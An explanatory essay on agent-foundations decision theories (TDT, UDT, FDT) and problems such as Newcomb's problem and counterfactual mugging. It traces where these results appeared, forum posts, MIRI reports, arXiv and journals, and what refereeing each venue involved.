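# Where the results of agent-foundations decision theory were published, what was refereed, and how they are misreported

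## The decision theories, the kinds of result and the kinds of publication

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Agent-foundations decision theory is a branch that developed from about 2009, mostly outside universities. Its centres are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, and two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Researchers in this branch study agents whose reasoning others can predict, copy or read, such as a program playing a game against another program that has its source code, or a person facing someone who has forecast her choice. Such cases cause problems for the two theories that philosophers usually defend, and the researchers have proposed several replacements.

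Agent-foundations researchers published their work on decision theory in forum posts, technical reports on MIRI's own website, preprints (papers made public without refereeing), journals, and the proceedings of conferences and workshops. The same idea may appear in three or four of these, in different versions. Later writers often cite an argument as though it were a theorem, or a preprint as though a journal had accepted it. To spot these errors, a reader needs to know something about the theories, the kinds of claim people make about them, and what is checked before work appears on a forum, on a preprint server or in a journal.

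### Newcomb's problem and five theories

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets it up as follows. An agent finds a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has already gone. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

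Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule: choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed. If dollars stand for utility, and the predictor is equally reliable about both choices, the sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the agent's probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes, and since the predictor will usually have foreseen this, she usually leaves with $1,000.

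Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The two camps disagree about which probabilities an agent should use when she weighs her acts. Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people.

EDT has its own awkward case, the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the usual reading, a follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while a follower of CDT smokes because abstaining would not protect her from cancer. Some philosophers have refined EDT so that its followers smoke, but those followers also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares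 want a single rule under which an agent takes one box and also smokes. Their theory has two forerunners in the same literature.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the computation she runs. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has in effect already computed that output, so the agent treats the contents of box B as depending on her choice and takes only that box.

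Updateless decision theory (UDT) comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong. Under UDT, an agent should choose what does best by her prior beliefs, without first updating on what she has observed. In effect, she selects a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and follows it whatever she sees.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, present functional decision theory (FDT) in their 2017 paper. Under FDT, an agent chooses the best output for her decision function wherever that function runs, whether in her own head, a twin's, or a predictor's model of her. The paper also gives this rule as a formula.

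### Five kinds of claim

Writings on these theories mix definitions, worked examples, informal arguments, conjectures and theorems, often on the same page, and each needs a different kind of support.

A definition fixes how an author will use a term. It can be useful, but it proves nothing about the world. For example, when two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function. They illustrate this with two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other will show it too, though neither calculator affects the other. The claim that Newcomb's predictor and the agent are related in this way needs a separate argument, because the predictor has only a model of the agent and does not literally run the agent's decision function.

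A worked example applies a theory to one problem. In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that her act cannot affect her twin's and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000. A follower of FDT asks what their shared reasoning should conclude and decides to cooperate, as does her twin, so both get $1,000,000. A follower of EDT also cooperates. The example shows what each theory implies in this problem, assuming the twins' reasoning really is the same, but not how the theories compare on other problems.

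An informal argument gives reasons for a conclusion without deriving it from stated axioms. Yudkowsky and Soares take one from Yudkowsky's earlier work, in which a follower of CDT is offered two binding contracts. One commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the predictor makes a prediction. The other commits her to not smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would gladly sign the Newcomb contract, because it makes the million much more likely, but she would refuse the smoking contract, because it doesn't improve her chances of survival. They conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to the decision, so one can consistently one-box and smoke. This is a good argument, but no proof rules out the objection that signing a contract beforehand is a different act from choosing between boxes after the predictor has left, and a defender of CDT can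 raise it while granting every step about the contracts.

A conjecture is a claim that its proponents believe but nobody has proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a well-known example from the theory of computation. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial memory, and every problem solvable in polynomial memory can also be solved in exponential time. Many complexity theorists believe that each of these classes of problems is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved either claim. An author who relies on a conjecture has to list it as an assumption, however many experts believe it.

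A theorem is a statement with a proof, and the example that matters most in this literature is Löb's theorem. Write □P for "P is provable" in some fixed formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what one can conclude about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb answered him three years later:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then Peano arithmetic proves P.

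By Löb's theorem, if a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if P is provable, then P" only for those P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because everything it proves about the natural numbers is true, so one might expect it to prove the implication for every P. If P is the false equation 0 = 1, then □P → P means that the theory is consistent, so a theory of this kind that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem also implies that Henkin's sentence is provable, and hence true. Löb also showed that Peano arithmetic can prove a version of his result about itself, □(□P → P) → □P. Researchers have since used the theorem to show that certain programs will cooperate after reading each other's code.

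Like other theorems, Löb's is a conditional: if certain hypotheses hold, then the conclusion holds. The proof vouches for the whole conditional and never for the conclusion alone. The theory has to contain enough arithmetic to express facts about its own proofs, and □ has to meet three conditions:

- if the theory proves P, it also proves □P;
- it proves that whenever P → Q and P are both provable, so is Q;
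- it proves □P → □□P.

Leaving out these three conditions can easily produce a claim such as "anyone who thinks that believing P would make P true will come to believe P". That claim is about people, whose beliefs need not meet any of the conditions, and Löb did not prove it. The same mistake is easy to make with a theorem that some kind of agent does best. Such a theorem has hypotheses about the agent and its environment, and a citation that omits them may attribute a false claim to the author.

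### What each venue checks

Nobody has to check a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum before it appears. Any checking happens afterwards in the comments. It can be quick and expert, and is sometimes better than a referee's report, but no one has a duty to do it. If a post has no objections, it may have convinced its readers, or nobody may have followed the proof. Authors can also edit a post years later, so the current version may differ from the one a commenter approved.

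The institute that employs the authors decides what review an institutional technical report gets. Colleagues have often read the draft closely, but no outside referee can block its release, and a report number and uniform cover don't show that an outside referee has read it.

arXiv, the server on which most mathematicians and computer scientists post their preprints, moderates submissions and does not referee them. Its moderators are volunteers with research degrees in their subjects. According to the server's page *Volunteer Moderators*, they make quick checks that a submission is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers, and if it looks acceptable they do nothing and it goes up. They can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, or that falls short of scholarly standards, but they send authors no comments and do not certify proofs. There is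 a partial exception for computer science, where, as The Decoder, a news site on AI, reported, arXiv now leans on outside peer review to filter survey articles and position papers. Ordinary research papers go through moderation as before. Many papers on the server have also passed refereeing somewhere else, so an arXiv listing by itself leaves a paper's status open.

Workshops and conferences vary more than any other kind of venue. Workshop organisers usually ask a few reviewers whether a short submission is relevant and worth discussing. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so authors can submit the same work elsewhere. Archival conferences publish permanent proceedings, and in computer science a paper in them can count for as much as a journal article. Several reviewers typically read each conference paper within a fixed period of weeks, and long proofs often go into an appendix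 that reviewers may skip.

Journals give the fullest review, but a philosophy journal and a logic journal ask their referees for different things. Under the Australasian Journal of Philosophy's *Instructions to Referees*, a referee considers whether the submission achieves its aims, which includes whether its argument is valid or cogent, and whether it is important for the journal to publish an article with those aims. The editors want a positive verdict on a paper that meets the standards of the discipline, even when the referee thinks its view is wrong. They tell referees not to recommend rejection merely because they have thought of an ingenious objection, though overlooking an obvious one can count against a paper. The *Information for Referees* of the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS) invites opinions on interest, originality, importance, competence and scholarliness,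 but does not list truth, and the editors may decide against a referee's recommendation. In practice, referees do not always show this restraint about whether a paper is right. A writer quoted in Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* complains that most reports in philosophy give too much weight to whether the argument succeeds.

One reason to ask referees to be willing to pass papers whose conclusions they reject is that philosophers have no established, reliable way of answering their substantive questions, as Katzav and Vaesen (2017) observe in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*. If referees passed only papers whose conclusions they accepted, a journal would print its referees' views. Katzav and Vaesen think that something close to this happens anyway. They found that from 1926 until at least 1940, under G. E. Moore's editorship, the journal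 *Mind* carried only three full-length papers in favour of absolute idealism, a school still active in Britain at the time. They also calculate, from a survey of philosophy journals, an average rejection rate of about 88% in 2013. At that rate, a rejection is weak evidence about whether a paper's argument is sound, and an acceptance means that some experts thought the argument worth publishing, so neither settles whether to one-box.

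A referee for a mathematics or logic journal has a more definite job than a philosophy referee, because mathematicians largely agree on what a proof is. Both judge whether a result is important, but the mathematics referee is also expected to say whether the proof is right. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, about journals that included the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. Refereeing a paper took his interviewees eight to ten hours on average. They worked through the key steps of a proof and trusted whatever looked routine, seldom reading line by line. Most journals asked for a single report, although the International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021) recommends at least three. The Union also places the final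 responsibility for correctness on the authors, as did everyone Greiffenhagen interviewed.

So even a refereed theorem can be wrong. Greiffenhagen's interviewees still preferred a refereed paper to one that exists only on a preprint server, and one of them said that refereeing "adds a bit of certainty". A result becomes more certain if other mathematicians later use it and it holds up. But Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove note that mathematicians cite results without checking the proofs in detail, so a long list of citations may rest on one referee's reading of the key steps.

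## Timeless and updateless decision theory: first stated in forum posts

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory first appeared in LessWrong posts in 2009. Yudkowsky originated TDT and Dai originated updateless decision theory, although later writers sometimes swap the two or credit both to Yudkowsky. Dai wrote up his theory partly because Yudkowsky had not published TDT, which Yudkowsky then summarised in answer to a question from Dai. Both theories bear on a puzzle that another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, had posted earlier that year.

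### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines Omega, an honest being that can predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. It now tells you all this, along with the news that the coin came up heads. You had not heard of the game before, and you will never meet Omega again. (Dai later set the coin this way round; in Nesov's post you pay on tails.)

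Paying now costs $100 and brings in nothing. Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse, because each starts from what she already knows, and she knows that the coin fell heads. Before the toss, the sums look different:

- Paying if asked: 0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refusing if asked: $0

Anyone who knew about the game in advance would gladly sign a contract to pay the $100. In Nesov's scenario nobody gets that chance, and he asked his readers whether giving up the money is "an example of winning". He had published the post by 20 March 2009, when another contributor replied to it. In July, a third contributor wrote *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, which credited Nesov with the scenario and with starting the biggest argument that contributor had seen on the site.

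The figure of $4,950 assumes that Omega is the only such being you might have met. One commenter invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega and nothing to people who would pay. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. (Another commenter, who set the payment at $1,000 instead of $100, got 9/29, or about 0.31.) Someone made the natural reply that Omega is standing in front of you and No-mega is not. But that reply relies on the evidence of having met Omega, and the argument for paying already requires the agent to set aside the evidence of how the coin landed. Under UDT the answer depends on the agent's prior, and the theory does not tell her which prior to have.

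### Dai's post and Yudkowsky's summary

On 13 August 2009 Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he described as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few of his own. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. The world is a program that calls S. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y, and so does any program that calls a logically equivalent subroutine with X. An agent's choice can therefore affect a predictor's working model of that agent.

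For each possible output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways in which the programs she cares about might run. She then picks the output that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E is a complete history of how those programs run and U(E) is its utility. At no point does she delete the histories that conflict with what she has seen and rescale the rest. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, her final balances are as follows.

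| Output on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Dai required only that choosing to pay make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely, by one percentage point with these stakes, so the predictor need not be perfect.

Despite the name, an updateless agent uses evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. As someone draws them, the agent states the probability that each ball will be red and earns a logarithmic score. The best outputs are the ones a Bayesian would give: 5/10 for the first ball, 4/9 for the second if the first was red, and so on. The agent's output depends on what she has seen, but she evaluates it by its consequences across all the histories she cares about, including those in which she would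 have seen something else.

Yudkowsky answered six days later in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Dai had asked why Yudkowsky never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation you have not done. Yudkowsky explains the connection with an early version of the two-calculator example that he and Soares later used. Suppose you know the full initial state of both machines but have not done the calculation. Under the usual rules for causal graphs, you should then learn nothing more about one display by seeing the other, but you do. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs an extra node for the abstract result of the calculation, with both displays downstream of it.

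He then treats the agent's decision as a node of this kind. She chooses the act A with the highest value of

Σ U(O) × P(O would follow if this computation yielded A | rest of universe),

summing over the possible outcomes O. To find the probabilities, she sets the node for her computation to A and works out what changes downstream, including in any copy or simulation of her. In Newcomb's problem the contents of box B are downstream, so she takes one box.

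TDT and UDT differ in the last part of the formula. A follower of TDT takes the known facts as given. In counterfactual mugging she knows that the coin fell heads, so she gives no weight to the $10,000 on tails and keeps her $100. Yudkowsky knew that his theory had gaps. On 20 July he had posted *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, as listed in LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, and that post links to Nesov's puzzle. In August he wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of the open problems "with their updateless decision theory", so crediting him with UDT contradicts his own account.

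*Ingredients* is a list of starting points for a theory. Yudkowsky claims that TDT gives good answers to 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, and names a few without working through them. He also lists arguments he leaves out, including one that a CDT agent would rewrite herself into a clumsy version of TDT. He had no general method for drawing the causal graph when computations depend on each other or are only loosely correlated.

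A commenter soon gave a case in which TDT does worse than CDT. Omega has two programs that run TDT, you submit a third program, and Omega pairs them at random for a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If you submit a program that runs CDT, each of Omega's programs has an even chance of facing its twin or yours. It gets 2.5 on average if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, because its twin will do whatever it does. So Omega's programs cooperate, yours defects, and you get 6. If you submit a program that runs TDT instead, all three cooperate and you get 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had not designed TDT for this class of problems, since Omega's programs respond to how your program decides as well as to what it does. That is a fair defence of the original claim, but it makes the claim narrower than "agents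 who follow TDT win".

### From acts to policies

Dai had often described his agent as finding the best function from inputs to outputs, but the rule in the August post has the agent look for the best output for just the input it has received. On 19 February 2010 he posted an example in which the two methods lead to different choices.

Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 considers what would follow if the algorithm they both run returned A on the input "1", and does the same for B. If she assumes that copy 2 would make the same choice as her, both options are worth nothing. If she assumes instead that copy 2 would make the opposite choice, both are worth $10, so she may as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so neither gets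 anything.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent put her input aside and compare whole policies. There are four here. "Always A" and "always B" pay nothing, while "A for copy 1, B for copy 2" and its reverse pay $10 each. Both copies run the same comparison and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same policy, and each then looks up her own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out formally. For every possible policy f, compute

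EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to history E if she implements f. Let f* be a policy with the highest total. On receiving input X, return f*(X).

When people define UDT as choosing the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, they usually mean the version that LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls UDT 1.1. The August 2009 post gives the earlier version, UDT 1.0, so it is a mistake to cite only that post for this definition. One participant in the early discussions thought the idea of choosing a whole strategy was "rather vacuous" because it made agents content with their own decision procedure more or less by definition and didn't explain how they were to find the best strategy.

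Dai acknowledged that he had left problems unsolved. In August 2009 he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the agent's beliefs about calculations it had not done, and he described the use of expected utility for such beliefs as a placeholder. He also had no method for translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. UDT 1.1 solved neither problem, and it works neatly only when all the agents share the same source code and preferences. Dai wrote that otherwise it may be impossible to derive a fair joint outcome from logical correlations alone.

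Dai disagrees with MIRI's later work about how to handle counterpossibles, which are suppositions that something logically impossible is true, such as that an algorithm returns an output it does not return. Soares, quoted on LessWrong, recalls that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal graphs for this. According to Soares, Dai wanted a method closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on her action using a probability distribution that includes uncertainty about logic. So it is a mistake to treat FDT as a new name for UDT that Dai agreed to.

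### Yudkowsky's 2010 report

The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) published Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) as its own report. It runs to more than 110 pages, and most of the first half is thought experiments, definitions and argument. Yudkowsky then reviews Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, extends them, and presents the decision procedure near the end. He also offers a little psychological evidence from asking four friends about Newcomb's problem and a variant of the smoking lesion involving ice cream. Three of them took one box and settled on the causal answer to the variant. He admits that the sample is small.

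The main argument rests on two definitions:

- A problem is *action-determined* if its outcome depends on nothing about the agent except acts that she has already performed.
- It is *decision-determined* if the outcome may also depend on the sort of decision she makes, including decisions she has yet to make, but on nothing else about her.

Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, since the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. Yudkowsky needs to restrict attention to a class like the decision-determined problems, because otherwise a predictor could reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and choosing that way would count as rational.

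He then introduces an agent called Gloria. In a decision-determined problem, each kind of decision d has an expected payoff u(d) that is the same for every agent. Gloria knows all these payoffs and makes the decision with the highest one. Any other agent gets the payoff u(d) of its own decision, which cannot be more than Gloria gets, so no agent systematically outperforms her.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion follows almost entirely from the definitions. Gloria is an ideal agent whom Yudkowsky defines by her success. Showing that an agent following TDT decides as Gloria does takes a further argument, and he claims this only for decision-determined problems that she fully understands. His definition also covers only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the payout on tails depends on what she would have done on heads, a decision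 she never faces if the coin falls tails, so the argument about Gloria does not extend to it.

Yudkowsky's abstract claims that, given the chance, followers of CDT or EDT will choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. He argues that a CDT agent who looks ahead can see that changing her own decision procedure will cause predictors to treat her differently, so she will resolve to do whatever Gloria would do, even in problems she has not yet thought of. But he also writes that he has never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utility of decision algorithms in general, and that arguments of this kind will stay less formal until someone invents one. Citing the report as proof that rational agents convert to TDT therefore overstates his claim.

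### Why neither theory reached a journal

Readers complained about the lack of a paper from the start. One commenter under Dai's post objected that people were discussing TDT as though it were real when Yudkowsky had published nothing on it. Another, in *What's the difference between an real artist and a poseur?*, called it "vaporware". Yudkowsky answered that any philosophically competent person who had read the books he referred to could reconstruct the theory from *Ingredients*.

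No refereed paper appears to set out either TDT or UDT in full. The fullest source for TDT is still the 2010 report, and LessWrong now describes TDT as replaced by FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares put forward in 2017. The sources for UDT are Dai's posts and write-ups by others, such as McAllister's.

Dai had little wish to publish in journals. In a forum discussion, he recalled finding an improvement to a widely used cryptographic method while he was an intern at an industrial research laboratory. He spent a month or two writing it up for a leading conference. The reviewers rejected the paper with comments so short that he could not tell how to improve it, and he concluded that none of them had understood the main idea. After that, he preferred to post his ideas informally and discuss them with people who were interested.

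Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford, did submit a related theory to journals. He started from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Armstrong argues in a technical report that a few principles settle what she should do once her decision is fully specified.

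For example, at each waking Beauty may pay x dollars for a ticket that is worth $1 if the coin fell tails. If she cares about her total winnings, the expected value of always buying is 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy at any price below about 67 cents, like someone who gives heads a probability of 1/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, the expected value is 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5 − x, so she should buy only below 50 cents, like someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2. Both calculations use the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this approach to agents who are not identical, and each agent decides as though she controlled all the decisions linked to hers. The theory plainly resembles UDT, though Armstrong says he is not claiming that it is the ideal decision theory, only that following it allows certain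 gains.

Armstrong later described the paper's rejections in the same forum discussion as Dai. The comment must be his, since the writer refers to "my paper" and another participant mentions "Stuart's" account. He had submitted it to seven journals in turn: *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some rejected it outright and others asked for revisions, but all eventually turned it down. Referees found it insufficiently important, were committed to treating the problem as one about probabilities, or disliked the explanation without agreeing on what was wrong with it. Armstrong thought he had answered a question that philosophers in the area were not asking.

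This account gives only one side, and the referees' reports are not public. Even so, the rejections are weak evidence about whether the theory is right. If every journal rejected nine in ten submissions regardless of merit, a paper sent to seven journals would be rejected by all seven nearly half the time.

### Academic predecessors

Some of the ideas behind TDT and UDT predate LessWrong. In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter argued that players in a prisoner's dilemma who know they are equally rational should expect to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. He called this superrationality, and Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of it. Hofstadter had no general decision rule, and his argument depends on the players reasoning alike. Yudkowsky also wanted to cover an agent facing a predictor quite unlike itself.

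David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), defended a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, arguing that people with this disposition do better when others can partly see what they are like. He too judged an act by the disposition behind it, but he was trying to explain why it is rational to be moral, and his argument does not involve shared computations. Gary Drescher came closer to TDT in *Good and Real* (2006), where he argued that an act can be a means to an outcome it does not cause. Yudkowsky cites the book among earlier alternatives to CDT and EDT.

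Edward McClennen's work on resolute choice matters more for UDT. In an example of his that Yudkowsky discusses, Row moves first and Column second:

| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row protects herself | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column does better by exploiting her, so Row protects herself and each gets 2. Both would prefer the outcome in which Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. Column could pay for a device that commits him to cooperating, which would leave him with, say, 2.8 instead of 3. McClennen argued that it is better to be a resolute agent, who carries out her earlier plan without such a device. A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) goes further by acting on the plan she would have made beforehand, even if she never considered the problem then.

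By 2009, academic philosophers were discussing this as "binding". Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) had argued in *Mind* that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves to a plan. Meacham (2009) rejected this claim in *Binding and Its Consequences*. His draft is dated 20 May 2009, nearly three months before Dai's post, and *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2010. In it he considers "cohesive" expected utility, on which an agent acts as she would have bound herself to act at the outset. This is the academic proposal closest to UDT, although Meacham's agent is not an algorithm with copies elsewhere in the world.

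Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* groups Meacham's proposal with FDT and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". Fisher's agent looks at which dispositions do well and acts accordingly, without asking where else her computation runs. Schwarz also discusses Wolfgang Spohn, who recommends that we bind ourselves to one-boxing before we know whether we will ever face Newcomb's problem. Spohn's paper appeared in *Synthese*, online in 2011 and in a 2012 volume, after TDT and UDT. Unlike Yudkowsky, he presented one-boxing as something causal decision theorists should accept.

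Schwarz is sympathetic to binding, but denies that it makes one-boxing a rational decision. An agent who has bound herself just carries out her plan when she reaches the boxes, without deciding anything. He also doubds that one-boxers do better overall. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in Newcomb's *original* problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so people who would two-box in the original get $1,001,000 and people who would one-box get $1,000.

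One reader replied that people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. This is an empirical claim about which problems we are likely to meet, and it may well be true. Yudkowsky's 2010 definition would exclude Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon acts on a decision you may never face. It excludes counterfactual mugging for the same reason, so a defender of UDT who counts the mugging as a fair test needs some other reason to dismiss Newcomb's Revenge.

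Even Nesov's puzzle may have had a forerunner. A commenter under his post wrote that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar idea in 2007, from someone named Korff. This is second-hand, so anyone citing it would first need to find Easwaran's own account. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls policy selection and logical counterfactuals "two recent insights", which could lead readers to think the whole approach began at MIRI. A referee of the later FDT paper complained that it passed over earlier work of this kind. Yudkowsky and Dai can fairly claim credit for trying to build a general decision rule around the agent's own algorithm, whose output may settle what happens in several places at once.

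## The 2017 paper on functional decision theory: a preprint that a journal rejected

Yudkowsky and Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory* on arXiv on 13 October 2017 and replaced it with a second version on 22 May 2018. Neither version is a refereed publication. They submitted the paper to a philosophy journal, which rejected it.

The text is older than the arXiv dates suggest. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the preprint, the first draft came before *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper that Soares wrote with the philosopher Ben Levinstein. The authors shortened that draft considerably after several rounds of comments from philosophers, and some of what they cut became the companion paper. They also dropped a discussion of proof-based decision theory, in which an agent searches for proofs of what would follow from its actions. MIRI presented the 2017 paper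 as the most complete stand-alone introduction to FDT and did not mention a journal submission.

### The recommendation and the decision

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post on his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote that he had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which he did not name. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. Schwarz thought their decision understandable.

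Online accounts of this tend to be only partly right. Schwarz did not recommend rejection and the decision was not his, though some accounts say he rejected the paper. Others say the paper received a "revise and resubmit". That is close to what he recommended and may describe the journal's decision in the earlier round, but it omits how the submission ended. His post mentions no other referee, so it is not evidence of what anyone else advised.

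He also separated his disagreement with FDT from his reasons for not recommending publication. He thinks the theory is wrong, but he is rarely convinced by the arguments in papers that journals do publish. He expects a paper to make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this one met only the first standard. He thought a few more rounds of major revision could probably have made it publishable, and he denied that the editors rejected it because its authors were outsiders. He added that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

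The draft he read differed from the arXiv text. He quotes a sentence on "fair" dilemmas, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". The second arXiv version has a similar claim in different words. He does not date the draft, so anyone who wants to repeat his objections as objections to the preprint has to check them against its text first.

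### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by an equation:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers ordinary facts and also the outputs of mathematical functions. One variable might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336.
- G is a graph of which variables change when another one does, whether the dependence is causal or logical.
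- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is one of the actions open to her.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E[V | …] is its expected value under the supposition that follows the bar.
- do is an operation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To apply do(Z = z), the agent sets the variable Z to z, recomputes everything downstream of Z in the graph, and leaves the rest as it was.

The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears twice with different meanings. On the left it is the action the agent chooses, and on the right it is a variable in her model that stands for her decision function's output before she knows it. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the letters on the right to mark the difference. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, so a model can refer to itself in this way even though it can look circular.

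In the same notation, a follower of EDT maximises E[V | x, ACT = a] and a follower of CDT maximises E[V | do(ACT = a), x], where ACT is the agent's physical act. FDT differs from CDT in two ways. The agent sets the output of her decision function instead of her physical act, so anything that depends on that function, such as a predictor's forecast, changes as well. She also uses her observation x only to determine which variable she sets, and does not condition on it.

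The second difference matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which comes from Gary Drescher. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent does see both full. Followers of CDT and EDT compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. A follower of FDT sets the variable for "my output on seeing a full box" and works out the consequences, including the 1% chance that the predictor is wrong. If she sees an empty box B, she will take both boxes and get $1,000. So the sums are:

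- Output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Output "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes only box B and leaves behind $1,000 she can see. In the second sum, she gives 99% of the weight to a situation where the box in front of her is empty.

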